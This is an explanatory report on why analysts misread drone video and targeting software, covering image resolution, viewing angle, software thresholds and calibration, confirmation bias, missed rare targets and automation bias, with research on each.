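Zooming in shows more detail but less of the surrounding area. A video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels covers 192 by 108 metres at 10 cm per pixel, but only about 38 by 22 metres, one twenty-fifth of the area, at 2 cm per pixel. A child running at 4 metres a second could enter the smaller frame and reach its centre in about five seconds. If the video also arrives two seconds late, the child is already 8 metres from where the analyst sees her.

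The viewing angle determines which parts of a scene are visible. A view from directly above shows what is behind walls but not what is under roofs or trees, and it doesn't show people's height. A slanted view shows height, but walls block part of the scene. With the camera 30 degrees above the horizon, a 3-metre compound wall completely hides a 1.2-metre-tall child standing within about 3 metres of its far side. The angle also affects how well people identify objects that are in full view. Sjaardema and colleagues cite research in which correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60% with the angle of view.

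The background matters as much. In 1983 tests, observers needed 0.5 cycles of detail for an even chance of detection in simple scenes and 2.5 in cluttered ones. If 2.5 cycles are needed, the chance of detecting the adult in the example drops from 97% to about 41%. The criteria also describe a group average, and individuals differ widely. In a 1969 test of recognising letters and other symbols, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%.

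Infrared hid the coloured markings on the hospital at Kunduz, but the evidence on whether infrared or visible pictures are easier to interpret is mixed. In a 2003 test that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, viewers needed more detail in infrared (11.5 cycles) than in visible light (7.5 cycles), perhaps because details such as paint did not show in infrared. In a 2008 test with small boats, they needed slightly less detail in infrared than in grey-scale visible pictures. An analyst therefore cannot assume that one sensor is better for every object.

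Movement helps observers identify what kind of person they are looking at, according to a US Army test published in 2010. In *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues dressed seven actors as nine kinds of people, including soldiers, insurgents, labourers and reporters. The actors carried rifles, rocket launchers, shovels, pipes, brooms or microphones. Observers, mostly active-duty military personnel, tried to say which kind of person each blurred picture showed. In daytime infrared, they needed about four times as much detail in a still as in a ten-second video. Some of the video's advantage came from the extra angles, because the videos showed all four sides of the actor and each still showed only one. The test took place on a grassy field in Maryland and used only men of average build, so it did not address the problem of children.

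Software usually compresses video before it reaches the analyst, discarding fine detail to save bandwidth. Compression smooths textures and edges and can blur a small object into the ground around it. Sharpening the picture afterwards does not restore the detail. Sjaardema and colleagues report a 2008 study in which boosting contrast did not significantly improve recognition, and the researchers suspected that the critical features had never been visible. Most feeds also lack sound, so an analyst cannot listen for whether a flash came from a gunshot or a welder's torch.

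Higher resolution also does not help if an image is out of date, as the imagery of the Minab school reportedly was. The capture date belongs in the report next to the description, particularly when the analyst describes what a building is used for.

### How recognition software fails

Recognition software works from the same pixels as the analyst, so all of these limits apply to it too. A box and a label on the screen do not mean that the software had more information than the analyst.

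The software does best on scenes like those in its training images. If its examples of trucks came mostly from clear days in the desert, it may miss the same type of truck under snow or camouflage netting, or from a lower angle. If nearly every missile launcher in the training images stood on a concrete pad, the software may respond partly to the pad rather than only to the launcher.

The software can also assign only the categories its developers gave it. Suppose those are car, bus, tank and launcher, and the camera passes over a long water tanker. Many systems divide a total of 100% among the available categories, so the tanker might score 70% for "launcher" because the other three fit even worse. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but they have to train it on some unknown objects, and the next one may look different from those.

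Someone has to choose the alert threshold, the score above which the software draws a box around a vehicle. Suppose there are 2,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. With the threshold at 90%, the software might box 6 launchers and 4 harmless vehicles, leaving 4 launchers unmarked. At 50%, it might box 9 launchers and 90 harmless vehicles, which gives the analyst 99 boxes to check. An unmarked vehicle is simply one that scored below the threshold, which may have been chosen for a different mission. Analysts who don't know the threshold cannot judge how strongly a screen without boxes suggests that no launchers are present.

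The confidence score is easy to misread. It is well calibrated if about 90% of the boxes that score 90% are correct. Calibration is not guaranteed, and a score that was calibrated in testing can become badly wrong in use even if the software has not changed.

Suppose developers tested the software on candidate objects, half of which were launchers, and 90% of the boxes scoring 90% were correct. The odds that an object was a launcher were 1 to 1 before it was scored and 9 to 1 after, so a score of 90% multiplies the odds by nine. If analysts then use the software in a region where only 1 candidate in 50 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and the same score raises them to 9 to 49, a chance of about 16%. An analyst who reads "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance and calls each of these objects a launcher would be wrong about five times out of six.

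These figures are invented to show the mechanism and do not describe Maven or any other product. To judge a real system, an analyst would need test results from the same sensor, region and season as the imagery under review, with misses and false alarms reported separately for each threshold.

### Teaching people where the evidence stops

The simplest lesson is to show trainees a degraded picture, ask for a report, and then reveal the ground truth. An instructor could show the figure on the sand at 10 cm per pixel, ask whether it is holding a rifle, and then show the same scene at 1 cm per pixel, where a man is holding a plank. It is just as important to repeat the exercise with real rifles, because otherwise trainees would learn only to answer "plank". The same method can teach trainees about what lies beyond the edge of the frame or behind a wall, and about the effect of changing an alert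 threshold.

Suitable images are fairly easy to make. In *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006) recorded 12 one-handed objects, some harmless and some potentially lethal, from 12 angles in visible light and infrared. They then tested how well people identified the objects as resolution fell. They did this to calibrate the Army's models of camera performance, but an instructor could use a similar set to show trainees the resolution at which they start guessing.

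Boettcher and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of teaching. Before the main experiment, observers had a briefing on what each kind of person looked like in most of the sensors, then took a qualifying test with immediate feedback on each answer. They had to score at least 95%, and the briefing and test together took less than an hour. This suggests that military personnel can learn such categories quickly when the training examples are good. But the study can't tell us whether the training improved their reading of blurred images, since every observer had qualified and there was no untrained group for comparison.

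Adomeit's and Boettcher's experiments both required observers to choose an answer, with no option for "cannot be determined". This is sensible for measuring cameras, but always choosing an answer is a bad habit for an analyst. In Boettcher's test, three of the nine categories were combatants, so someone guessing at random would call a reporter or a labourer a combatant a third of the time.

Adding "cannot be determined" to the form is not enough, because a trainee could avoid every error by choosing it for every image. An instructor can discourage this through scoring, for example by making a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 4, and "cannot be determined" score 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only when p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, or when p exceeds 80%. A trainee who answers "adult" or "child" on 100 poor images and gets 65 right scores −75, while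 one who answers only the 40 clearest and gets 36 right scores 20. The penalty should reflect the harm a wrong report would do to the mission, and the set needs plenty of images that do contain the answer.

The instructor also needs to know which images do not show enough to tell an adult from a child. Ground truth alone cannot identify them, because the figure may really be a child even though no viewer could have known. Using the Johnson method, the instructor can show each image to a group of experienced analysts and check whether they do better than chance. If they split evenly between "adult" and "child", the correct answer is "cannot be determined". None of these experiments tested whether practising with that answer makes analysts' later reports more accurate or only makes analysts report less.

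## How do expectation and attention change what an analyst sees?

When an image fits a rifle and a plank equally well, an analyst who names one of them is relying on information from outside the image, often a report received beforehand. Using the report is not a mistake in itself, since it may be right. It becomes a problem when it also changes how the analyst gathers and weighs the evidence meant to test it.

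An analyst watching live video looks for evidence and interprets it at the same time, so a single warning can cause confirmation bias in several ways.

### From a warning to a reading

Suppose an informant says that two men will bury a bomb tonight beside a culvert, a pipe that carries water under a road. A drone's infrared camera later shows two men digging there.

Because of the warning, the sensor operator keeps the camera in a tight frame on the culvert. A wider view would show half the village out digging in the fields because tonight is its turn to use the canal water, which would explain the digging at the culvert better than any close-up. Within the frame, the analyst looks for a weapon, a wire or a lookout, and pays less attention to where the water is going.

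A search like this can mislead even when every observation is accurate. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the number task that psychologist Peter Wason used in 1960 to introduce the idea of confirmation bias. People see the sequence 2-4-6 and try to discover its rule by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" tends to try 1-3-5, hears that it fits, and becomes more confident. But the rule is "any three ascending numbers", and 1-3-5 fits both rules. Checking whether the men at the culvert look up when a car passes is the same kind of test, because farmers look up at cars too.

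The warning then shapes how the analyst interprets ambiguous acts. One of the men lays something long and thin in the hole, and the analyst takes it for a wire rather than a water pipe. To judge how strongly this act suggests a bomb, the analyst needs to know how often bombers do it and how often farmers do. In experiments where people can choose which information to receive, they typically ask only about the explanation they already have in mind.

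After that, each reading depends on the ones before it. Once the analyst has typed "two men planting device", a third man who brings a sack becomes a supplier, and the house they walk to becomes a safe house. A commander who receives these labels may count three separate signs of a plot, but all three depend on the object being a wire. If it was a water pipe, the analyst has no grounds for calling the man a supplier or the building a safe house.

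### Three other biases that resemble it

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three other biases that could lead the same analyst to the same wrong answer.

| Bias | What goes wrong | At the culvert |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | A belief affects which evidence people seek and how they read it | The analyst takes a pipe for a wire because of the warning |
| Anchoring | People start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little | The analyst starts at 80% and drops only to 70% after seeing water flow through the trench |
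| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely than they are | A bomb on another road last week makes this one seem likely |
| Representativeness | People judge by resemblance to a type and neglect how common the type is | The men look just like bombers in a training film, and the analyst forgets how many farmers dig at night |

The distinction matters for training because the biases can need opposite corrections. Representativeness leads an analyst to give background knowledge too little weight, while confirmation bias can lead to giving it too much. An instructor who tells everyone to forget the intelligence and trust the video might reduce confirmation bias but make representativeness worse. Anchoring can occur even when an analyst rates every piece of evidence fairly, if the analyst still does not move the overall estimate far enough.

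### When the warning should count

Suppose that one in 100 pairs of men who dig beside this road at night are planting a bomb, which gives odds of 1 to 99. The informant's record justifies multiplying those odds by 25, which raises them to about 1 to 4, a 20% chance. The analyst then sees the men run a wire to a ditch, which bombers do six times as often as farmers. The odds rise to about 6 to 4, a 60% chance.

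A second analyst who sees the same wire but has not heard the warning should multiply odds of 1 to 99 by six and arrive at a probability of about 6%. The two analysts' estimates differ by a factor of ten even though they watched the same video, yet neither analyst is biased. The first becomes biased if the warning also makes the wire seem like stronger evidence than it is, as may have happened with the containers in Kabul. However, if the informant specifically said that the bombers would use a wire, the wire really is stronger evidence.

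People can also count the warning twice without misreading anything. Suppose the first analyst reports "60% likely to be planting a bomb". The commander, who has also read the warning, assumes the 60% comes from the video alone and adds the warning to it. This multiplies the odds by 25 a second time and raises the chance to 97%. The analyst could have prevented this by reporting the wire, and how strong it is as evidence, separately from the overall conclusion. The same error occurs when two reports look independent but come from one informant.

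### What analysts did in experiments

Researchers have tested whether working analysts overweight evidence in this way, though mostly on problems other than drone video. In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of Army tactical intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would use to attack. The analysts then received 45 more items of evidence. Nine supported each of the two most likely routes and the rest were neutral, which gave the analysts no reason to become more confident in either route, but their confidence tended to rise anyway. They usually recognised when an item contradicted their view, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted it.

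Cheikes and colleagues, working at MITRE, a non-profit research company that serves the US government, tried to repeat this result. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts for a median of nine and a half years. The participants read 60 emailed items of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from friction, and deliberate sabotage. No one has settled which is right, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

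The evidence came in four rounds of 15 items. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the three causes according to how likely each seemed. They also rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each cause, on a scale from −2 to +2. The more points people had given a cause, the more favourably they rated the next round's evidence about it, with a combined correlation of 0.31.

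Participants' beliefs mostly changed how much weight they gave the evidence, and rarely whether they thought it counted for or against a cause. Of 984 ratings of items that the researchers considered relevant to a cause, only 14 went in the opposite direction to the researchers' own. Participants sometimes treated items that the researchers thought irrelevant as significant, but not especially in favour of the cause they preferred. These findings may not apply to images, because a paragraph of expert testimony is hard to read as its opposite, whereas a grey shape going into a hole could be either a pipe or a wire.

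The evidence for anchoring was weaker. The researchers had arranged the items so that friction would look most likely by the end, yet on average participants still favoured the ramming explanation. However, participants did not always agree with the researchers about how strong the items were, so some may have been right not to switch, given how they judged the items.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines nine correlations from the same 24 people as though they were independent. It also does not prove that belief caused the ratings. Most participants had studied mathematics, computing, physics or engineering, and one who knew a lot about static electricity might reasonably have favoured friction from the start and found the later evidence for it convincing.

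Half the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which analysts rate each item of evidence against every explanation in a grid and concentrate on what contradicts each explanation. The method made no difference to the bias among participants with analysis experience. Among those without experience, the correlation was 0.19 for those who used the method and 0.77 for those who did not, but these groups had only seven and five members.

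*Confirmation Bias in the Analysis of Remote Sensing Data*, by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, reports a second MITRE experiment, this one closer to imagery analysis. It tested ten professional analysts of spectral data, which record how strongly a surface reflects different wavelengths and so help identify its material. The six problems were civilian, such as finding an oil leak or a polluted shoreline. Each came with a suggested hypothesis, which the data supported in three problems and contradicted in the other three.

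Five analysts worked as they normally would. At each step from the hypothesis to the sensor reading, the other five used a template to record what else could have produced the same result. For example, an apparent chemical leak might be the remains of an earlier spill, a similar chemical or a sensor fault.

| | Accepted a true hypothesis | Accepted a false hypothesis | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
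| Usual method | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 19 minutes |
| Template | 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 31 minutes |

If accepting a true hypothesis counts as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 without the template and 2.2 with it. Each row comes from only five people, but if the difference is real, the template helped analysts tell true hypotheses from false ones and didn't just make them reluctant to say yes.

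It is less clear that the suggested hypothesis caused the false alarms. Every analyst received the suggestion, and the false problems may have been harder than the true ones. A colleague of the researchers suggested instead that accepting the hypothesis when in doubt could be sensible caution, because missing a chemical spill is worse than raising a false alarm. Lehner and colleagues reply that this does not fit all the problems or explain why the template helped. A group given the same data without the suggestion would have tested its effect more directly. After the Kabul strike, analysts who had not heard about a white Corolla could have provided a similar comparison.

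### Looking without seeing

Expectation can also make people miss something in plain view because their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

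Analysts are supposed to report a child near a target, whereas a gorilla in a lung scan has no medical meaning. Looking for civilians in general may still be harder than looking for a particular vehicle. In a laboratory experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and for anything in broader categories at the same time. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. When only one target in five came from a category, they missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category targets. An analyst who has to find one blue van while watching for "any sign of civilians" has a similar mix of targets.

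Finding the van could then make the civilians harder to spot. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, another review, uses the traditional name for this, "satisfaction of search". People may stop looking once they have found something, as the name suggests, or the first find could occupy their attention while they keep looking.

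People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When one display in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a display had none. In a later version with X-ray images of luggage, people missed 46% of the rare targets.

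In one set of follow-up experiments, people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer, so some of these misses were slips. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect outside the laboratory, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

How often each kind of target appears seems to matter too. In a phone game about screening luggage, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who regularly finds trucks could therefore still be poor at finding a type of launcher that appears once a year.

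Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as hits, which suggests that people demand more evidence and also give up sooner. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) tested moving displays, which are closer to full-motion video, and found that early quitting was not the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public and attributed the misses mainly to inattention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since a reminder to search for longer will not help someone whose mind wandered while they searched the whole picture.

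Demanding more evidence for a rare target can be the right policy. In signal detection theory, the decision threshold with the lowest expected cost is to report a target when

L > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the proportion of cases that contain a target and L is how many times likelier the viewer's impression would be if a target were present than if it were absent. If both errors cost the same, L needs to exceed 1 when half the pictures contain a target, and 99 when one in 100 does. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for the rare target comes back down to 1. Hours of empty road give an analyst a good reason to think that bombs are rare, but they do not make a missed bomb any less costly.

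If the same effect occurs with drone video, an analyst could make opposite errors in the same week. Routine watch, where almost nothing happens, would raise the analyst's threshold for reporting something and lead to misses, while an urgent warning would lower it and lead to false alarms.

### The pull of the video feed

Useful information also reaches a crew by radio, in typed messages and in reports from people on the ground. McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008), in *Seeing is believing?*, tested how live video affects the use of such information. Eight incident commanders, the officials who direct emergency responses, managed a simulated disaster with a feed that imitated drone video. The journal version, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, reports that nearly all of them missed important changes that appeared in other sources but not in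 the video. The commanders also searched less widely and compared their sources less often.

The study is unusually relevant because its participants were experienced and worked with something like a drone feed. However, there were only eight of them, and they were handling a civil emergency. The video may have had the same effect in Kabul when the late report of a postponed attack came in, but fear of losing the car could explain that decision just as well.

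Oron-Gilad and Parmet studied a patrol that received video from an unmanned ground vehicle. People with the feed took longer to orient themselves and respond to threats than people without it. They also reported a higher workload, more frustration and more difficulty attending to their surroundings. These effects probably came partly from having to look away from the real scene, whereas an analyst at a desk doesn't have to watch for threats nearby. A chat window is more likely to compete with the imagery for the analyst's attention.

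### What expertise protects against

Expertise seems to help people notice some surprises. Four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla, while none of the people without medical training did. Skilled basketball players are also better than novices at noticing a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), which summarises both results, reports an experiment in which professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. The gorilla was irrelevant to matching the prints, and part of the analysts' skill is ignoring irrelevant details.

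In medicine, expertise also affects where attention goes first. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found that a nodule in a briefly shown chest X-ray drew radiologists' attention to its side of the image, even when it was irrelevant to their task. Untrained people did not react this way. Nodules are about 1.5 times as common in the right lung as in the left, but this modest difference in where to expect them did not make the radiologists look to the right first.

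Experience only partly protects analysts against missing targets and weighing evidence in a biased way. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional training had not stopped screeners from missing rare targets. In the battleship experiment, the correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.23 for people with analysis experience and 0.47 for people without it, so the bias was weaker but still present. Lehner and colleagues found no consistent link between experience and accuracy among their ten spectral analysts, but all ten were professionals, so the result does not show how they would compare with beginners.

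None of these experiments tested drone analysts looking for civilians. If the radiology results carry over, years of searching for weapons will make analysts better at noticing weapons, but may do little to help them notice a child unless they have also spent time searching for children.

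## How does a decision aid change the operator's judgement?

Software that marks vehicles in imagery can make up for some failures of attention, because it searches the last frame of a night shift in the same way as the first. But the box it draws around a vehicle pulls the analyst's eye away from the rest of the image, and the label gives the analyst an answer before they have formed their own. Both effects can cause errors the analyst would not have made alone.

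### The two errors of automation bias

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment with students on a simplified flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that prompted them when a gauge needed a response. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to prompt them or gave a wrong prompt. Students with the aid missed far more of the unprompted events than students with only the gauges (errors of omission). Many also obeyed a wrong prompt even though the gauges contradicted it (errors of commission).

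Reading a gauge is much easier than reading an infrared picture, so the size of these effects may not carry over to imagery. An example shows how errors of omission could still occur there. Suppose a batch of imagery contains 100 missile launchers, of which an analyst working alone would find 70, and software draws boxes around 80. An analyst who looks only at the boxes would find 80, while one who confirms those and then searches the rest of the imagery as carefully as when working alone should also find 70% of the other 20, for a total of 94.

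The second analyst misses 14 launchers because of automation bias but still finds more than someone without the software. If the software boxed only 60 launchers, an analyst who didn't search outside the boxes would find fewer than one working without it. These calculations assume that the launchers the software misses are no harder for a person to find than the others. Camouflage probably hides launchers from both people and software, in which case searching outside the boxes would reveal fewer than 14 more.

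Errors of commission can be fatal, as in two accidents in 2003 in which the US Patriot air-defence system contributed to three deaths (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). The system's automated tracking failed, as did the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human mistakes and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also played a part. The operators' reliance on the system was therefore partly a policy of their organisation.

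### Why people stop checking

Checking the software's labels takes time and usually finds no error. If 98% of the labels are right and a proper check takes a minute, an analyst spends 50 minutes on average to find one error. On a busy shift, skipping some checks can be sensible, at least for labels that nobody will act on.

Skipping a check seems to work almost every time. In operations, ground truth rarely arrives and an unchecked wrong label looks the same as a right one, so analysts can come to trust the software more without any evidence that it is reliable. Even feedback can mislead a new user. Software that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting its first 20 labels right, and a user who sees this might well conclude that it never fails.

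Chatbots seem to have a similar effect. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time scrutinising a chatbot's answers. They sometimes relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners. They also argued that people can look at information that contradicts the software without taking it in, much as most of the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla. If so, a log showing that an analyst opened the image before confirming a label is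 weak evidence that the analyst examined it.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

Horowitz and Kahn studied which people rely on such advice by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers.

The task was to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which Kahn and Horowitz later also asked West Point cadets to do. Participants first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

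Participants then did ten timed test rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and their first answer stood. The instructions described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained for the job or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomised the type of teammate, its description and whether its advice was correct.

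Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right only about half the time, it must have contradicted their first answer in about half of those rounds, regardless of their skill. They therefore switched to the advised answer in at most about 46% of the disagreements.

The adviser's description made surprisingly little difference. Calling the adviser extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, while a harder picture raised it by three or four. Horowitz and Kahn also report that people switched more for a human when both kinds of adviser were described as well tested, and more for an algorithm when neither was. Those differences must have been small, because the better description raised switching almost equally for both.

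Their main finding concerns AI background, their index of a person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They had predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would trust it too much, and those who know a lot would fall in between. After adjusting for factors such as age and education, they estimated that the chance of a person changing their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

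Those figures probably overstate the drop at the top. The published formula gives 16% only at an index of 1, but the highest score in the sample summary was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as at the bottom. Few people scored near the top, since the average was 0.23 and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so whatever led some people to learn about it may explain the curve instead.

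A larger problem is that the experiment counted all switching, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to almost any trained adviser, and participants could not know that the advice was right only half the time. The peak in the middle of the curve could be overconfidence in AI, as Horowitz and Kahn believe, or participants may have sensibly recognised that they were guessing.

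They argue that the general public can reasonably stand in for military personnel on this task, because fairly junior staff would do it and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. In their later comparison, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, which weakens that argument.

### Unreliable advice in a simulated drone strike

People deferred to the AI more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. Participants saw eight grey pictures of places, one after another, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

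In each of 12 rounds, participants gave an answer, received a robot's opinion, answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction, given before the first round, included a warning that it could make mistakes. Its advice was random and contradicted the participant half the time.

| | University, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
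| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference to its influence. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. Online, a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box changed people's minds in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid. This suggests that imagery software, which shows its advice in a box on a screen, can be persuasive without a face or a voice.

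People did use some judgement about when to change their answers. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, and were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. In the university experiment, the initial confidence of those who kept their answer averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have worked out that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them so often. But 12 rounds may be too few to tell. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate robot in about four rounds, and with a random robot in six. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the random robot as with the accurate one. Participants also weren't told whether their earlier answers had been right.

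When there are only two possible answers, it makes sense to switch to the adviser's whenever the adviser is more likely to be right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so switching fitted their beliefs, but they were wrong to hold those beliefs on almost no evidence. The experiments are good evidence that people give great weight to software of unknown quality, but they don't show how people would treat software with a published error rate.

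Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. The task tested memory for a symbol, and participants could not zoom in, replay the video or ask anyone else. An analyst who can do those things has a better way to settle a disagreement with the software than deferring to it.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to bystanders. The cadets had no AI support, an AI that leaned towards attacking, or an AI that leaned towards restraint. The AI's leaning influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they had AI support. These decisions were about acceptable risk, so the influence does not show that the cadets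 misread what they saw.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Algorithm aversion is harder to find in the record of military accidents. The usual example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew believed a fighter was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, so the incident is presented as a case of a crew ignoring correct information from a computer.

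It's an awkward example, because Aegis displayed the altitude but did not advise anyone that the aircraft was harmless. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected, which is closer to confirmation bias than to distrust of a machine. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer used the case for the opposite lesson, arguing that the crew deferred to the computer because it displayed the aircraft as an assumed enemy. The accident is poor evidence for either error because it can be used to illustrate both. A record of what the crew looked at, and whether anyone noticed the climb and dismissed it, would settle the question.

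Experiments give clearer examples of distrust, though distrust depends partly on the kind of advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants received advice from either a human or a robot. Several of those advised by the robot questioned whether it could give ethical advice at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Some refused to credit the robot even when they agreed with it.

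This isn't algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because no ground truth shows that the moral advice was better than the participants' own judgement. But it does suggest that people can distrust software on one question and defer to it on another. An officer might refuse to let software decide whether a strike is justified, but accept without checking its claim that the building is empty, even though the strike's justification may depend on that claim.

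### When the software agrees with a mistake

Most attempts to detect automation bias focus on cases where the person and the aid disagree, because people visibly change their minds in those cases. Agreement can also do harm. In Holbrook's experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right.

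Agreement between the analyst and the software deserves more confidence when they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose an analyst correctly classifies 80 of 100 vehicles as military or civilian.

| How the software reaches its answer | Times they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| It is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the analyst's | 68 | 64, or 94% |
| It is right 80% of the time, but it makes 12 of its 20 errors on vehicles that the analyst also gets wrong | 84 | 72, or 86% |
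| It repeats whatever the analyst suspects | 100 | 80, or 80% |

The middle row is likely when the analyst and the software work from the same poor picture. If a shadow makes a farm trailer look like a launcher, it may well mislead them both. They will then agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An analyst who treats it as fully independent confirmation will be overconfident, and nothing on the screen will prompt a second look.

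Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this effect in 28 trained pathology experts. Pathologists examine tissue for disease, and the participants estimated by eye what percentage of the cells in each image were tumour cells. This task is routine, but experts often disagree on the answer. The participants judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. Each time, they judged half of the images against a timer.

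When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's mistaken first estimate, the expert's final answer tended to stay closer to the AI's. Experts also became more confident when the two estimates agreed. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which the AI's estimate falsely confirms the expert's error.

Some of that closeness would appear even if the experts had ignored the software. A pathologist who estimates about 60% in both rounds will be close to an AI estimate of 62% without being influenced by it. Rosbach and colleagues also report that the experts gave agreeing and conflicting advice different weight, which is harder to explain if they ignored the software. A second round without AI for some of the images would have shown how closely the experts repeated their own estimates.

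Under time pressure, the experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI overall, and whether it matched their first estimate made less difference. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, since people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already think. One possible explanation is that the experts had less time to form a view of their own for the software to confirm. If analysts react the same way, a faster pace of targeting would replace one bias with another, with fewer analysts clinging to their first reading and more simply accepting the software's label. Researchers who measured only confirmation bias could easily mistake this change for an improvement.

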